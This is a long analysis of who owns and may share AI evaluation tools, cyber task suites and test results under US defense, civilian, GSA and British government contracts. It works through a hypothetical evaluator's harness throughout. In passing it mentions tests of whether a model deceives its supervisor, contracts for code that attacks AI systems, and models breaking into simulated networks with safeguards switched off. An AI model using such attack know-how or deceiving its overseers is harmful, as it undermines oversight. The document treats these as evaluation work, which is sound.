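A government purpose is any activity in which the US government is a party. The definition expressly includes competitive procurement, cooperative agreements with international defense organisations, and sales or transfers to foreign governments, but it excludes commercial use. While the licence lasts, the contractor has the exclusive right to use the material commercially and to license others to do so.

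An outsider must sign a standard nondisclosure agreement before receiving the material, unless it is working under a government contract that contains clause 252.227-7994, which sets similar limits. Under the agreement, the recipient may share the material only with subcontractors and suppliers who need it and have also signed. The recipient must also protect the material from leaks and destroy every copy within 30 days after an agreed date.

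The agreement lets the original contractor sue the recipient directly. The contractor has few other remedies, because under clause 252.227-7989 it releases the government from liability for authorised disclosures and agrees to seek relief only from the outsider who misuses the material. If a rival evaluator sold Quillback's module to a bank, Quillback would have to pursue the rival, not the Pentagon.

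The licence nominally lasts five years, and either side may ask for a different period. The period begins when the parties sign the contract, subcontract or modification that required the development, or when the government exercises an option that required it, regardless of the delivery date. When the period ends, the government's rights become unlimited.

Under the blanket purchase agreement, the five-year government purpose rights period is better read as starting with each order, because the agreement alone did not require anyone to develop anything. If the period started with the agreement, in January 2022, it would end in January 2027 even for software that an agency ordered last month. A contractor can avoid the doubt by having the order state the start date.

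Contractors can also lose these protections through poor paperwork. Before the award, a bidder must list the material it wants to restrict. It can add to the list later only because of new information, or because of an inadvertent omission that would not have affected the choice of winner. It must also mark what it delivers with the prescribed legend, which for government purpose rights includes an expiry date. Unmarked material loses its protection, as it does under the civilian clause, unless the contractor corrects the mistake in time.

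The prescribed legend for restricted rights still cites clause 252.227-7014, which the deviation has removed. A contractor should probably copy the faulty wording and explain the error in a covering letter, because the government may ignore a contractor's own version if it is not corrected within 60 days of an official's notice.

### Quillback's code under three licences

Suppose a defense office signs Quillback's award on March 1, 2026, and the work ends on February 28, 2027. Quillback has never offered its harness to the public, so the rules for commercial software do not apply. The award is also not one of the special small-business research awards, which protect the contractor's data for much longer.

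The government gets only restricted rights in the old harness, and only if Quillback delivers it. Unless the contract allows more, the government may run the program on just one computer at a time, which makes a harness that normally runs hundreds of tasks in parallel almost useless. These restrictions never expire, so the agency cannot publish the harness without Quillback's consent. As under the civilian clause, the government gets unlimited rights in any user manual that Quillback must deliver.

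The government gets government purpose rights in the scheduling module. Quillback may be able to separate some subroutines that worked before the award and keep restricted rights in those. Starting March 1, 2031, the agency could use the rest of the module for any purpose, including releasing it publicly without Quillback's consent. If the parties had added the module through a modification signed on September 15, 2026, that date would be September 15, 2031.

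Because the five years run from signature, Quillback would have only four years of commercial exclusivity left if it finished the module on the last day of the award. Exclusivity could also end sooner if Quillback agreed to a shorter period, published the code without restrictions, or delivered it unmarked and failed to correct the mistake.

The agency paid for all the scripts that build the simulated networks in the 120 tasks, so it has unlimited rights in this code. It may publish the code as soon as it has a copy, subject to export controls and other national security rules. Quillback can assert copyright in the scripts without an official's permission, but its copyright does not prevent the agency from distributing them. The defense clause is therefore safer than the civilian one for an agency that wants to publish a harness it has fully paid for.

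Research contracts may contain an exception called Alternate I, which stops the government from publishing listed items if the contractor publishes them for sale first, within 24 months of the scheduled delivery date. The restriction lasts as long as people can reasonably buy the items. An agency that plans a free public release should leave Alternate I out of the contract, or at least leave the harness off its list.

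The agency will need a copy of the module to use its right to publish it in 2031, but the award does not list the module as a deliverable. Clause 252.227-7995, the defense counterpart of 52.227-16, would let the agency place an order later, but only until February 28, 2030, a year before the agency's rights in the module become unlimited. That order could cover only what Quillback created during the award, so the agency might receive new code that does not run without the older half. The agency would do better to list the complete module as a deliverable from the start.

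### Test results

A separate rule gives the government unlimited rights in "studies, analyses, test data, or similar data" produced for the contract, if the contract specified that work. This rule overrides the funding test for technical data. Quillback's award required it to run the tasks and report on them, so the agency has unlimited rights in the transcripts, scores and report, and would have them even if Quillback had paid half of the computing bill.

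The rule does not cover work that nobody ordered. Suppose Quillback runs the same tasks on two older models at its own expense, for comparison with the new model. It can keep or sell those results, as long as it leaves them out of the report. If the agency wants the comparison, it should name the older models in the contract.

The rule also does not give the agency the harness that produced the results, because software has its own funding test. But the agency could argue that the test data includes Quillback's older instructions and tool descriptions, which appear in the transcripts, so Quillback should deal with these before delivery, as it should under the civilian clause.

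### Is a task database covered at all?

The 120 tasks are harder to classify. The defense clause gives the government rights in software, software documentation and technical data. As under the civilian clause, a table of prompts and answers is a database, not software, so the defense clause covers it only if it is technical data, meaning recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature".

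Evans and Conroy argue that some databases fall into neither category, so the standard clauses give the Pentagon no rights in them. Their example is a database of claims in a government benefits program and how each was resolved. They advise defense contractors to consider making this argument for their own datasets. They were writing about the older text, but the new definitions leave the same gap.

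Quillback's tasks are probably safe from this argument. A task that asks a model to exploit a flaw in a web server is technical in the ordinary sense, and a question about virology is scientific. Tests of a model's behavior are less certain to be safe. A suite that checks whether a model flatters users or deceives its supervisor may consist entirely of everyday conversations. A contractor could call these ordinary prose, and the agency could reply that a psychologist's questionnaire also consists of ordinary sentences but is still a scientific instrument. Both arguments are reasonable, so an agency should not rely on winning the dispute.

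If the tasks are technical data, the licence again depends on who funded them. The agency paid for all 120, so it has unlimited rights in them. This rule applies to contracts that do not require the contractor to develop or produce "items, components, or processes". A contract for evaluations alone qualifies, but one that also covers test hardware may not.

The limited rights licence may not cover questions that Quillback wrote on its own initiative before the award. It covers data related to privately developed items, components or processes, and data created at private expense "in the performance of a contract", and an older question bank may be neither. Quillback should list the bank before the award and have the contract state what the government may do with it.

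The agency might instead try to rely on the rule for test data, arguing that the phrase covers the questions a model has to answer, as it often does in machine learning. But the defense clause lists test data beside studies and analyses, which suggests that it means the results of a test. Even if the agency's reading prevailed, the rule would apply only to technical data, not to a suite of everyday conversations.

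Contracting officers can avoid this problem by negotiating a specific licence, which the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War directs them to do when the government needs rights it does not have. A short paragraph that lists the prompts, answer keys and rubrics and states the government's rights in each would be enough. Without that paragraph, an agency could hold a complete copy of a behavioral test but have no licence under the clause to copy or share it.

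### Who else could receive the code

Suppose the defense office has copies of all three pieces of code and wants to share them. The table shows what the office may do before March 2031 without asking Quillback.

| Recipient | Old harness (restricted rights) | Scheduling module (government purpose rights) | Task scripts (unlimited rights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival evaluator | Only for narrow purposes, such as fixing or adapting it under a service contract | Yes, for government work, if bound to nondisclosure | Yes |
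| US civilian agency | Yes, if the defense office destroys its own copies and notifies Quillback | Yes | Yes |
| AISI | No | Yes, if bound to nondisclosure and export rules allow it; use limited to US government purposes | Yes, if export rules allow it |
| Model developer | No | For a government test, if bound to nondisclosure; not for commercial use | Yes |

The rival evaluator benefits most from government purpose rights. Because competitive procurement is a government purpose, the office could give the module to every company bidding for the next contract, and the winner could use it to test the next model. Quillback would lose the advantage of being the only firm with the code, but it would still be the only one that could sell it to banks or AI developers.

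The definition clearly allows a transfer to AISI, since it includes transfers to foreign governments and is not confined to military bodies. It is less clear how AISI could use the module afterwards. A joint test with CAISI would qualify, because the US government would be a party to it. If AISI used the module alone to advise British ministers about a British concern, a US government purpose would be harder to identify. A written agreement on permitted uses would be safer than relying on the argument that a permitted transfer would be pointless if AISI could not use the module.

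AISI might also object to the standard nondisclosure agreement, which requires the recipient to compensate the US government for claims arising from misuse and lets a private American company sue the recipient directly. A British government department may not be willing or able to sign that without changes. If Quillback is willing to cooperate, asking it for a direct licence could be quicker.

Whether a model developer may use the module depends on why it is running the test. It could receive the module to help the government test an unreleased model on the developer's own servers, but it could not then add the module to the system it uses to check its products before every launch. Voluntary tests before release fall between these cases, because the government learns about a model's dangers and the developer learns whether the product is ready to sell. The clause does not define "commercial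 purposes", so an agency that plans such tests should describe the permitted use in the nondisclosure agreement.

The narrowest licence on any part of a program can block a transfer of the whole program. If Quillback delivered the old harness and the new module as a single piece of software, the office could not give that software to AISI, even though it could give AISI the module. Someone would have to separate the module first and make it work with another harness, such as AISI's own Inspect. Agencies that expect to share code should ask for separable components with documented interfaces.

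### Five years and the useful life of a cyber test

A cyber test may stop challenging the best models long before a five-year licence ends. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, a company network with no deliberately planted way in and a security design that had passed a review (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*).

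On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and its chief executive wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

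AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra starting access, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. But success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, though their median times still differed, at 15.4 and 42.6 hours according to Constantin. Older tests have also become too easy for the strongest models. Claude Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of cyber tasks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

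If a US defense office and a contractor had shared the cost of a range like Zero Energy, and a model had beaten it five months after they signed the contract, the government purpose licence would still have four years and seven months to run.

The government could use the range freely throughout that period and have other contractors run it, so its own testing would not suffer. The delay would mainly affect outside researchers who wanted to inspect the range while its results still mattered, and developers who wanted to use it on their own products, because both would need the contractor's permission. The contractor would have exclusive commercial rights in a test that the best models always pass.

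A range keeps some value after the best models beat it. The UK AI Security Institute still uses The Last Ones to track open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the institute's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models trailed the strongest models by 6 to 10 months, and it later found narrower gaps. A beaten range might therefore stay useful for about another year, but probably not for another four and a half years.

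A harness usually lasts longer than any one test, because evaluators can keep loading new tasks into it. Five years of exclusivity seems reasonable for Quillback's scheduling module but much too long for a cyber range. Since the period is negotiable, an agency could ask for one year on mixed-funded ranges and tasks and leave five years on the harness. The contractor would lose few sales from the shorter period.

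An agency that wants to keep its tasks secret should be more careful about shortening the period. The standard nondisclosure agreement protects the contractor's restrictions, and the prescribed legend states that no restrictions apply after the expiry date. A rival evaluator that still had a copy of the tasks might then be free to publish them, unless separate terms with the agency required secrecy.

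## Tools the contractor already had: commercial licences, small-business awards and reuse by others

The standard civilian and defense clauses are designed mainly for work a contractor does for the government. If an agency instead buys a harness already on the market, the seller's licence determines most of what the agency may do with it.

### Commercial licences

If Quillback starts selling its harness to banks for a yearly fee, the harness becomes commercial software. Part 12 of the FAR requires agencies to buy such software under the licence the seller customarily offers the public, provided that licence complies with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The defense rules follow the same policy.

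A typical licence lets one customer's staff run the program but often forbids them to modify it, inspect its source code or give it to anyone else. Under those terms, CAISI could run Quillback's harness on a new model, but it could not adapt the code if the model needed a different interface, and it could not give the harness to a second evaluator to repeat the test. Even restricted rights, the narrow licence in the standard clauses, would let CAISI modify the program.

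Federal law overrides some commercial terms. For example, the Antideficiency Act forbids open-ended financial commitments, so an agency cannot promise to cover a seller's losses without limit. But federal law does not cancel an ordinary ban on modification or transfer. An agency that needs to modify or transfer a tool has to negotiate for those rights before it buys.

The codified FAR has an optional clause, 52.227-19, that guarantees the government some minimum rights whatever the seller's licence says. The government may modify the software and share it with its support contractors under the same limits. A company that helps CAISI operate the harness is a support contractor, but a rival hired to check Quillback's scores independently may not be. If an agency plans an independent check, the contract should list that check as a permitted use.

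The seller's terms may also be easy to overlook. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies can order from, defines "commercial supplier agreements" to include terms that appear on a screen during installation (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

Many agencies never receive a copy of the software. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that most contracts were for services and most licences covered software the vendor hosts. One of these purchases, the Army's Project Linchpin, included a contract for test and evaluation services. With a hosted harness, the agency loses access when its subscription ends. The vendor may also update the scoring code between two tests, making the scores no longer comparable. An agency that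 wants to track models over several years should require the vendor to keep old versions available.

Agencies will probably encounter these licences more often, because a 2025 executive order directed them to buy commercial products wherever practicable. Using an existing contract is faster but can restrict the terms. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they had used an existing contract for an AI planning tool to meet a deadline, but could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

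### Small-business research awards

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program sets aside federal research money for small companies. Even when an SBIR award pays for all of the work, the company keeps much more control than it would under an ordinary research contract.

The Small Business Administration's 2019 policy directive requires the government to protect the data that a company generates under an award for at least 20 years from the award date. During that period, officials may use the data within the government but may disclose it outside only for narrow purposes, which do not include helping competitors bid for the next contract. Afterwards, the government may use the data for government purposes and let others do so on its behalf. As usual, the protection excludes user manuals and basic interface descriptions, and the company must mark everything else.

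If a civilian agency had given Quillback an SBIR award on March 1, 2026, to write the 120 cyber tasks, the agency would have to wait until March 1, 2046, to give them to a rival evaluator. Under the standard civilian clause, it could have done so as soon as it had a copy. The SBIR wait is 15 years longer than the defense rules' wait for full rights in the scheduling module, which Quillback partly funded. Because cyber tests become outdated so quickly, the protection would last for the suite's whole useful life.

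Other US agencies could still use the tasks, but AISI would need Quillback's consent. The 20-year rule would not keep the tasks secret, because it restricts the government but not the company. Quillback could sell the tasks to the developer whose model the agency wants to test, unless it had separately promised not to.

The protection continues in later contracts, so if another agency pays Quillback to extend the suite, the new tasks get their own 20-year term. Federal law also requires agencies to prefer the original company for such follow-on work where practicable. An agency may buy wider rights after the award, but it may not make them a condition of the award, so Quillback could refuse to sell them.

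Quillback should still check which period its award states. The codified civilian clause for these awards, 52.227-20, is older than the directive and sets a period of only four years from acceptance of the work.

SBIR money is therefore better suited to a harness that a company will maintain and sell for years than to tasks that an agency wants to share with allies.

### Open-source parts

Almost every harness contains code that its seller did not write. Quillback may have built its product on Inspect, whose licence permits commercial reuse, and on dozens of free libraries. The company owns the copyright only in its own additions. It cannot assign copyright in the rest to an agency, and it would have no basis for marking a public library as confidential.

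How far Quillback can restrict the combined product depends on the licences of its parts. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices, so Quillback can sell the harness as a closed product. "Copyleft" licences are stricter. The GNU General Public License (GPL), for example, requires anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code to make the whole program's source code available to recipients and let them share it on the same terms.

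If Quillback built its harness on a GPL component and delivered a copy, the agency could pass the harness, with its source code, to a rival evaluator or to AISI. A restricted rights marking would contradict the licence. Quillback could avoid this by keeping the harness on its own machines and delivering only transcripts, since the GPL's obligations begin with distribution. It could also replace the component before the sale.

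The Environmental Protection Agency's contracting officers must include an open-source clause whenever they buy custom software, under 48 C.F.R. § 1539.2071. The same rule discourages them from using Alternate IV of the standard civilian clause, which lets a contractor assert copyright in all its new work without asking permission. An agency buying a harness could also ask each bidder to list the open-source components and their licences, which would show early what the bidder can promise.

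### GSA's clause for AI purchases

In 2026 GSA proposed much broader government ownership for AI purchases. It published a draft clause, 552.239-7001, on March 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The draft drew on Memorandum M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 guidance on buying AI.

The March text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government ownership of all "Government Data" and "Custom Developments". Government Data meant everything the government or someone acting for it submitted to an AI system, and everything the system produced in performing the contract, including logs and synthetic data. Custom Developments were changes made specifically for the government to an AI system or to "associated implementations or workflows". The contractor would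 keep its underlying AI system and any earlier or independently developed intellectual property. It could use the government's data and developments only to perform the contract, and would have to delete them when the contract ended.

The draft would have applied to an evaluator working under a GSA contract, since it covered contractors that used AI in performing a contract as well as those that sold it. If an agency had ordered Quillback's tests under such a contract, the government would have owned the transcripts as outputs and the 120 tasks as inputs, while Quillback would have kept its existing harness. Ownership of the scheduling module would have been less clear. According to *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, an alert on JD Supra, the government would have claimed any code that a contractor wrote specifically for it to implement the AI. Quillback could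 have argued that it designed the module for all its customers.

Owning the transcripts might not give the government a copyright, because often nobody holds a copyright in a model's replies. The practical effect would have been to stop the contractor, Quillback, from keeping this year's transcripts to compare with next year's, or using them to improve its own grading model.

Other parts of the draft suited evaluators poorly. The draft restricted human review of Government Data to what was strictly necessary for providing the AI system or responding to incidents, although evaluators are paid to read transcripts. It also banned foreign AI systems from the work. An evaluator hired to test a Chinese model would have broken the contract by testing it, yet CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The parties to an order could have agreed to change the data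 terms but not the ban.

Under a separate provision, all benchmarks "developed or used by the Government" to test the AI it buys would count as Government Data, and the government would not have to show them to the vendor. Read literally, "used" would give an agency ownership of a benchmark it had only licensed from Quillback. But a contract with a chatbot vendor cannot transfer Quillback's property, so the provision would matter to Quillback mainly if it had signed the same clause itself.

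### Industry's objections and the final text

The Coalition for Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that the clause would bar a contractor from applying even a bug fix found during government work to its commercial products. It also argued that when work combines a company's older code, its own new spending and public money, the company would need strict version control and separate accounts for each source of funding to keep the government from claiming all of it. The association predicted fewer bidders and higher prices, and asked GSA to return to the approach of 52.227-14, the standard civilian clause.

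GSA published a revised draft on June 17. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version applied only where a large language model would process Government Data, and it replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models. It protected "Background Data", meaning a contractor's older proprietary content, even where a model used it in its answers. It also exempted contractors from disclosing source code or trade secrets. The June version limited the government's use of the contractor's AI system to the work described in the contract, whereas the March draft had allowed use for any lawful government purpose.

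GSA did not relax its ownership terms. The law firm PilieroMazza noted that the government would still own all Government Data and Custom Developments. Alston & Bird reported that speakers at a public session in July argued that logs and metadata should not count as outputs, and that the definition of custom development could stop integrators from reusing their own tools. PSC (2026), an association of government service contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked GSA to narrow the ownership terms too.

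GSA issued the final text of the clause as a class deviation in late September 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it in new contracts from October 19. Officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA has promised formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, but has given no date.

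The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a narrower scope. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product in which a language model is a material feature, and that model receives or produces Government Data. The clause is removed from the contract if the contractor uses language models only in its internal systems. The definition of outputs now excludes Background Data, other companies' proprietary data and technical information generated by the system.

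GSA also defined "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is privately doing. A log showing that an agency had run hundreds of virology questions in one week would seem to qualify. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test. She thought the final version helped clarify what needs protection, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*.

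*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* does not list Custom Developments among the changed definitions, so the government probably still owns them where the clause applies. The main question for an evaluator is now whether the clause applies. The table gives the most likely answers for three purchases made through GSA.

| Purchase | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| A report on another company's model, with transcripts | Applies | Probably does not apply, because the agency is buying a report and not a language model |
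| A harness that uses a language model to grade answers | Applies | Probably applies if the grader is a material feature and the agency uses it |
| A chatbot that the agency tests with its own benchmarks | Applies | Applies, and the government may run automated tests on it |

The first answer is the least certain. If the agency supplies secret tasks and Quillback sends them to a developer's model, a language model has processed the government's information. Under the final text, a contracting officer may also apply the clause to AI tools that a contractor uses internally. Quillback should ask the officer to state in the order whether the clause applies.

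The rules on open models also matter for a harness with a built-in grader. Under the final clause, a prime contractor need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to open-source components, or to fully open models, whose makers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. The exception does not cover models whose makers publish only the weights. Many capable free models are in that group, and some of the best are Chinese. Speakers at the July session pointed out that a contractor often has no contract with the publisher of such a model and so cannot impose terms on the publisher. Quillback would find it easier to deliver a harness that works with whichever grading model the agency chooses.

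The clause applies only to purchases through GSA, so it would not automatically affect a contract that NIST wrote and signed itself. But the White House has told agencies to move more of their common purchases to GSA, and more evaluation work may move there too.

### Who should own new tools

The argument for government ownership begins with the risk of depending on one supplier. If only Quillback can run the 120 tasks, the agency must either hire Quillback again at whatever price it asks or pay for a new suite and lose the comparison with earlier models. A lack of data rights can also prevent sharing. FEMA officials told GAO that they could not share the outputs of a model that assesses disaster damage with other federal and state partners because they had not obtained the necessary rights at the award stage.

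Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said data ownership and intellectual property rights were a challenge in buying AI. Officials running Maven, an AI program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, struggled to decide which rights they would need to keep future contracts competitive. They held a two-day meeting on the subject with legal, program and contracting staff, but afterwards still wanted more training on the contract clauses.

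M-25-22 is meant to prevent this kind of dependence, which procurement officials call vendor lock-in. It directs agencies to include contract terms on lock-in and on each side's ownership and intellectual property rights. Solicitations should encourage bidders to offer knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear licensing terms. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the vendor to carry out the terms on rights and data. The memorandum covers purchases of AI, so it may not apply to a contract for test questions alone, but the same terms would be useful there. For an evaluation, portability would mean that the agency receives the tasks, answer keys and logs in formats that work with another harness.

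The case for contractor ownership is based on incentives. Few firms can write a good test of whether a model can break into a network, and most of them have other customers. A firm that can sell its harness to banks and AI developers may charge the government less for the first version, and it has a reason to keep the software working as models change. An agency that owns the code has to pay someone to maintain it. Even with all the files, the agency might still need the original team. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample thought the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

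Neither side has strong evidence about evaluation contracts in particular. GAO chose the 13 purchases it reviewed to show a range of cases, not to represent all AI purchases. The prediction that bidders would leave comes from an association of sellers, and the final clause is too new for anyone to have tested that prediction.

But FEMA needed permission to share the outputs, which a licence could have given it, so its case does not show that the government needs to own what it pays for. With unlimited rights and a delivered copy, an agency could hire a second evaluator or send the tests to AISI while the contractor kept selling them. Ownership mainly adds the power to stop the contractor from reusing the work.

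That power has little value for a harness, because the agency loses nothing when a bank runs the same software. It matters much more for secret test questions, which become useless if the contractor sells them to a model developer. An agency could therefore leave the harness with the contractor, take a licence broad enough for other evaluators and allied institutes, and own the secret questions or forbid their reuse. Some officials made a similar argument to GAO, saying the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms.

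A contractor will charge more for tasks it can never reuse. The agency could ask bidders for two prices, one with reuse allowed and one without, to learn what exclusivity costs. Agencies would benefit from sharing these prices, but GAO found that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, including which data rights terms had worked. All four agreed to start collecting them.

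## British and European contract terms for evaluation work

US agencies usually leave ownership with the contractor and take a licence. British departments and the European Commission more often take ownership of new work, so the contractor's main concern is how much of its own work it may reuse. AISI's contracts differ on this, even between two made with the same supplier within a few months.

### Crown copyright

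Under section 163 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the Crown, meaning the British state, is the first owner of copyright in anything its officers or servants write in the course of their duties. The tests that AISI's own staff write are therefore Crown copyright, which can last 125 years.

Contractors are not servants of the Crown, and the 1988 Act dropped a rule from a 1956 statute that also gave the Crown copyright in work others did under its direction or control. If AISI pays a company to write 120 tasks, the company owns the copyright in what its employees write, and a freelance expert owns the copyright in their own questions. The National Archives' *Crown copyright* explains that the Crown can still acquire copyright by assignment. The Act requires the owner to sign a written transfer. Britain has no equivalent of the American made-for-hire agreement for commissioned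 tests.

A buyer that does not obtain an assignment of copyright usually has only an implied licence, and English courts keep such licences narrow. In a 1998 High Court case, Robin Ray, a consultant, had catalogued and rated music for the radio station Classic FM under a contract that did not deal with copyright. The judge held that Ray owned the copyright in his work, and that the station could use the catalogue for its British broadcasts but could not license it to stations abroad. By the same reasoning, if AISI commissioned a test without a written transfer of copyright, it could probably run the test but might have no right to send it to CAISI.

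When a civil servant and an outsider write something together, Crown copyright covers only the civil servant's contribution. In Britain, each co-owner needs the other's consent to copy or license the work. Joint authorship could easily arise in evaluation work. According to Stotles, AISI promised the supplier of its chemistry and biology tests detailed guidance on every deliverable. Guidance alone does not make anyone a co-author, but an AISI scientist who rewrites half of a rubric may well become one.

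### The standard contracts

British departments rarely rely on these default rules, because their standard contracts cover ownership explicitly. Three are in general use: the Short Form Contract for simple purchases, the Mid-Tier Contract, and the Model Services Contract for complex services, usually worth more than £20 million. Public bodies can also order AI work through RM6200, a government list of approved AI suppliers with its own terms.

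| Terms | Who owns new work | What the contractor may do with new work | Government's rights in the contractor's older material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Form (version 1.4) | Government | Perform the contract and exploit the work commercially | Perpetual licence, for using the deliverables and the new work |
| RM6200 (version 1.0.1) | Government | Perform the contract only | Perpetual licence, for using the deliverables, including a replacement supplier's |
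| Mid-Tier | The buyer chooses from five options | Depends on the option | A licence that depends on the option |
| Model Services | Normally government | Normally perform the contract only | A licence; the contractor keeps ownership |

DSIT, AISI's parent department, used the Short Form for *Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement*, a contract with the security company Gray Swan. Each side keeps its "Existing IPR", meaning intellectual property rights in anything it developed independently of the contract, before or during the work. The government owns the "New IPR" in whatever the supplier creates under the contract. The supplier gets a free licence to use, copy and adapt the new work, both for the contract and for "commercially exploiting" it.

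The supplier cannot transfer that licence, and the clause mentions sub-licensing only to subcontractors helping with the contract. This wording easily covers a company that runs tests for customers on its own machines. It does not clearly allow a company to sell copies of its software, because every customer needs a licence. An open-source release requires a licence to everyone, so the supplier would need the government's agreement.

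Public bodies place RM6200 orders on a form called DPS Schedule 6. The Crown Prosecution Service's *DPS Schedule 6* (2024), an order for AI consultancy, reproduces version 1.0.1 of the general terms. The buyer again owns all new work, and the supplier may use it only during the contract to fulfil its obligations. The Government Commercial Agency, which took over from the Crown Commercial Service in April 2026, now lists version 1.0.2. Its ownership rule is probably the same. The Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6* (2023) amends the relevant clause of version 1.0.2, but the buyer still owns the new work, and the supplier and its approved subcontractors may use it only for the contract.

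The Mid-Tier Contract does not set a default owner for intellectual property. Its *Mid Tier Schedule 06 Intellectual Property Rights* (2025) offers five options, in separate versions for contracts with and without IT services, and the buyer must keep one and delete the rest. The first gives the government ownership and the supplier only limited rights. A similar list in Contracts Finder's *Call-Off Schedule 12 (Intellectual Property Rights)* also includes an option that lets the supplier keep using work the government owns, and another that leaves ownership of new software with the supplier. Some buyers choose supplier ownership. Sell2Wales' *Schedule 6 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025), part of a Welsh contract that appears to use the Mid-Tier form, gives the supplier ownership of even the source code of software it writes specially for the buyer, and the buyer's licences normally continue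 after the contract ends.

The Model Services Contract normally transfers specially written software and other new work to the government. Under Find Tender's *Schedule 27 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025), which uses version 2.2 of the contract, the supplier keeps its own software, its background IP, and any know-how or trade secrets inside the specially written software. A department could therefore own a harness while the supplier still owned the method that makes it work. If that method is a way of getting the best performance out of a model, the department should make sure its licence covers the method.

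The Mid-Tier and Model Services options come from the government's *Intellectual property rights guidance note*. DSIT, AISI's department, helped write the note, so it knows these choices well. Buyers can also change the simpler forms. The Short Form has a space for optional intellectual property clauses, where DSIT entered "Not applicable" for Gray Swan. RM6200 lets buyers add special terms that override the general ones.

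### What AISI has bought, and on what terms

DSIT has released the signed order form for some purchases, with names and prices blacked out. For others, only an award notice is public, which gives the supplier and the price but no ownership terms.

| Work | Supplier and value | Published ownership terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation and advice, 2024 | Pattern Labs, £293,151 | None |
| Cyber capability and safeguards | Gray Swan, price redacted | Government owns; supplier may exploit commercially |
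| Private cyber tasks | Rethink Priorities, £545,000 | Government owns; supplier may use only for the contract |
| Safeguards survey | Faculty, about £299,000 | Government owns, on the standard RM6200 terms |
| Subject redacted, December 2024 | Faculty, price redacted | AISI owns; supplier may reuse, subject to AISI's objection |
| Fund for outside evaluations | Smarter Society, £2.3 million | None |
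| Chemistry and biology tests, 2025 | £950,000 | None |
| Cyber and autonomy research | Rethink Priorities UK, £5 million | None; ordered through RM6200 |

Pattern Labs, an American security firm, worked for AISI from February to April 2024. The price rose from £195,434 to £293,151 when DSIT extended the work (DSIT, 2024). DSIT held no competition because, according to its *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), for technical reasons only Pattern Labs could supply the services. A supplier in that position can bargain hard over ownership, but neither notice shows whether Pattern Labs did. AISI hired the firm again that September for almost £460,000. PublicTechnology quotes the second contract, under which Pattern Labs would deliver code for new attacks on AI systems, defences against them, and sets of harmful requests that models should refuse. Other customers could use all of these,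 so the missing ownership terms may have mattered a good deal to the company.

Two purchases of cyber tasks show how much the supplier's rights depend on the contract form. DSIT (2025) describes the Rethink Priorities order as "capture the flag" evaluations, in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. The signed order, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6* (2024), calls them private evaluations and uses version 1.0.1 of the RM6200 terms. Its special terms cover only insurance and possible early termination. Under the standard terms, Rethink Priorities therefore gave up ownership of the tasks and had no right to reuse them after the contract ended.

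Gray Swan got the better deal, because it could exploit its new work commercially under the Short Form terms. Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, a notice for what appears to be its project, describes "structured non-public capture-the-flag scenarios". The confidentiality clause might not have stopped Gray Swan from showing these scenarios to a model developer, because the clause protects information one party receives from the other, and Gray Swan would have written the scenarios itself. DSIT redacted the specification, which may contain a stricter rule. Without one, Gray Swan could sell the non-public scenarios even though AISI would own them.

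AISI later used terms between these two positions. In October 2024 it ordered a survey of AI safeguards from the British company Faculty. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6* (2024) for that order lists "None" under special terms. Two months later a second order with Faculty, also on DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6* (2024), gave AISI ownership "for an indefinite term" and Faculty a perpetual licence. Faculty must tell AISI before reusing anything, and AISI has "the right to refuse any such re-use with reasonable justification".

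This term suits evaluation work well because Faculty could reuse a general tool after sending a notice, and AISI could still block the sale of live test questions. But the term does not define a reasonable justification or set a deadline for AISI's reply. A supplier about to sign with another customer would want both, and would also want to know whether one notice covers all later uses of the same tool.

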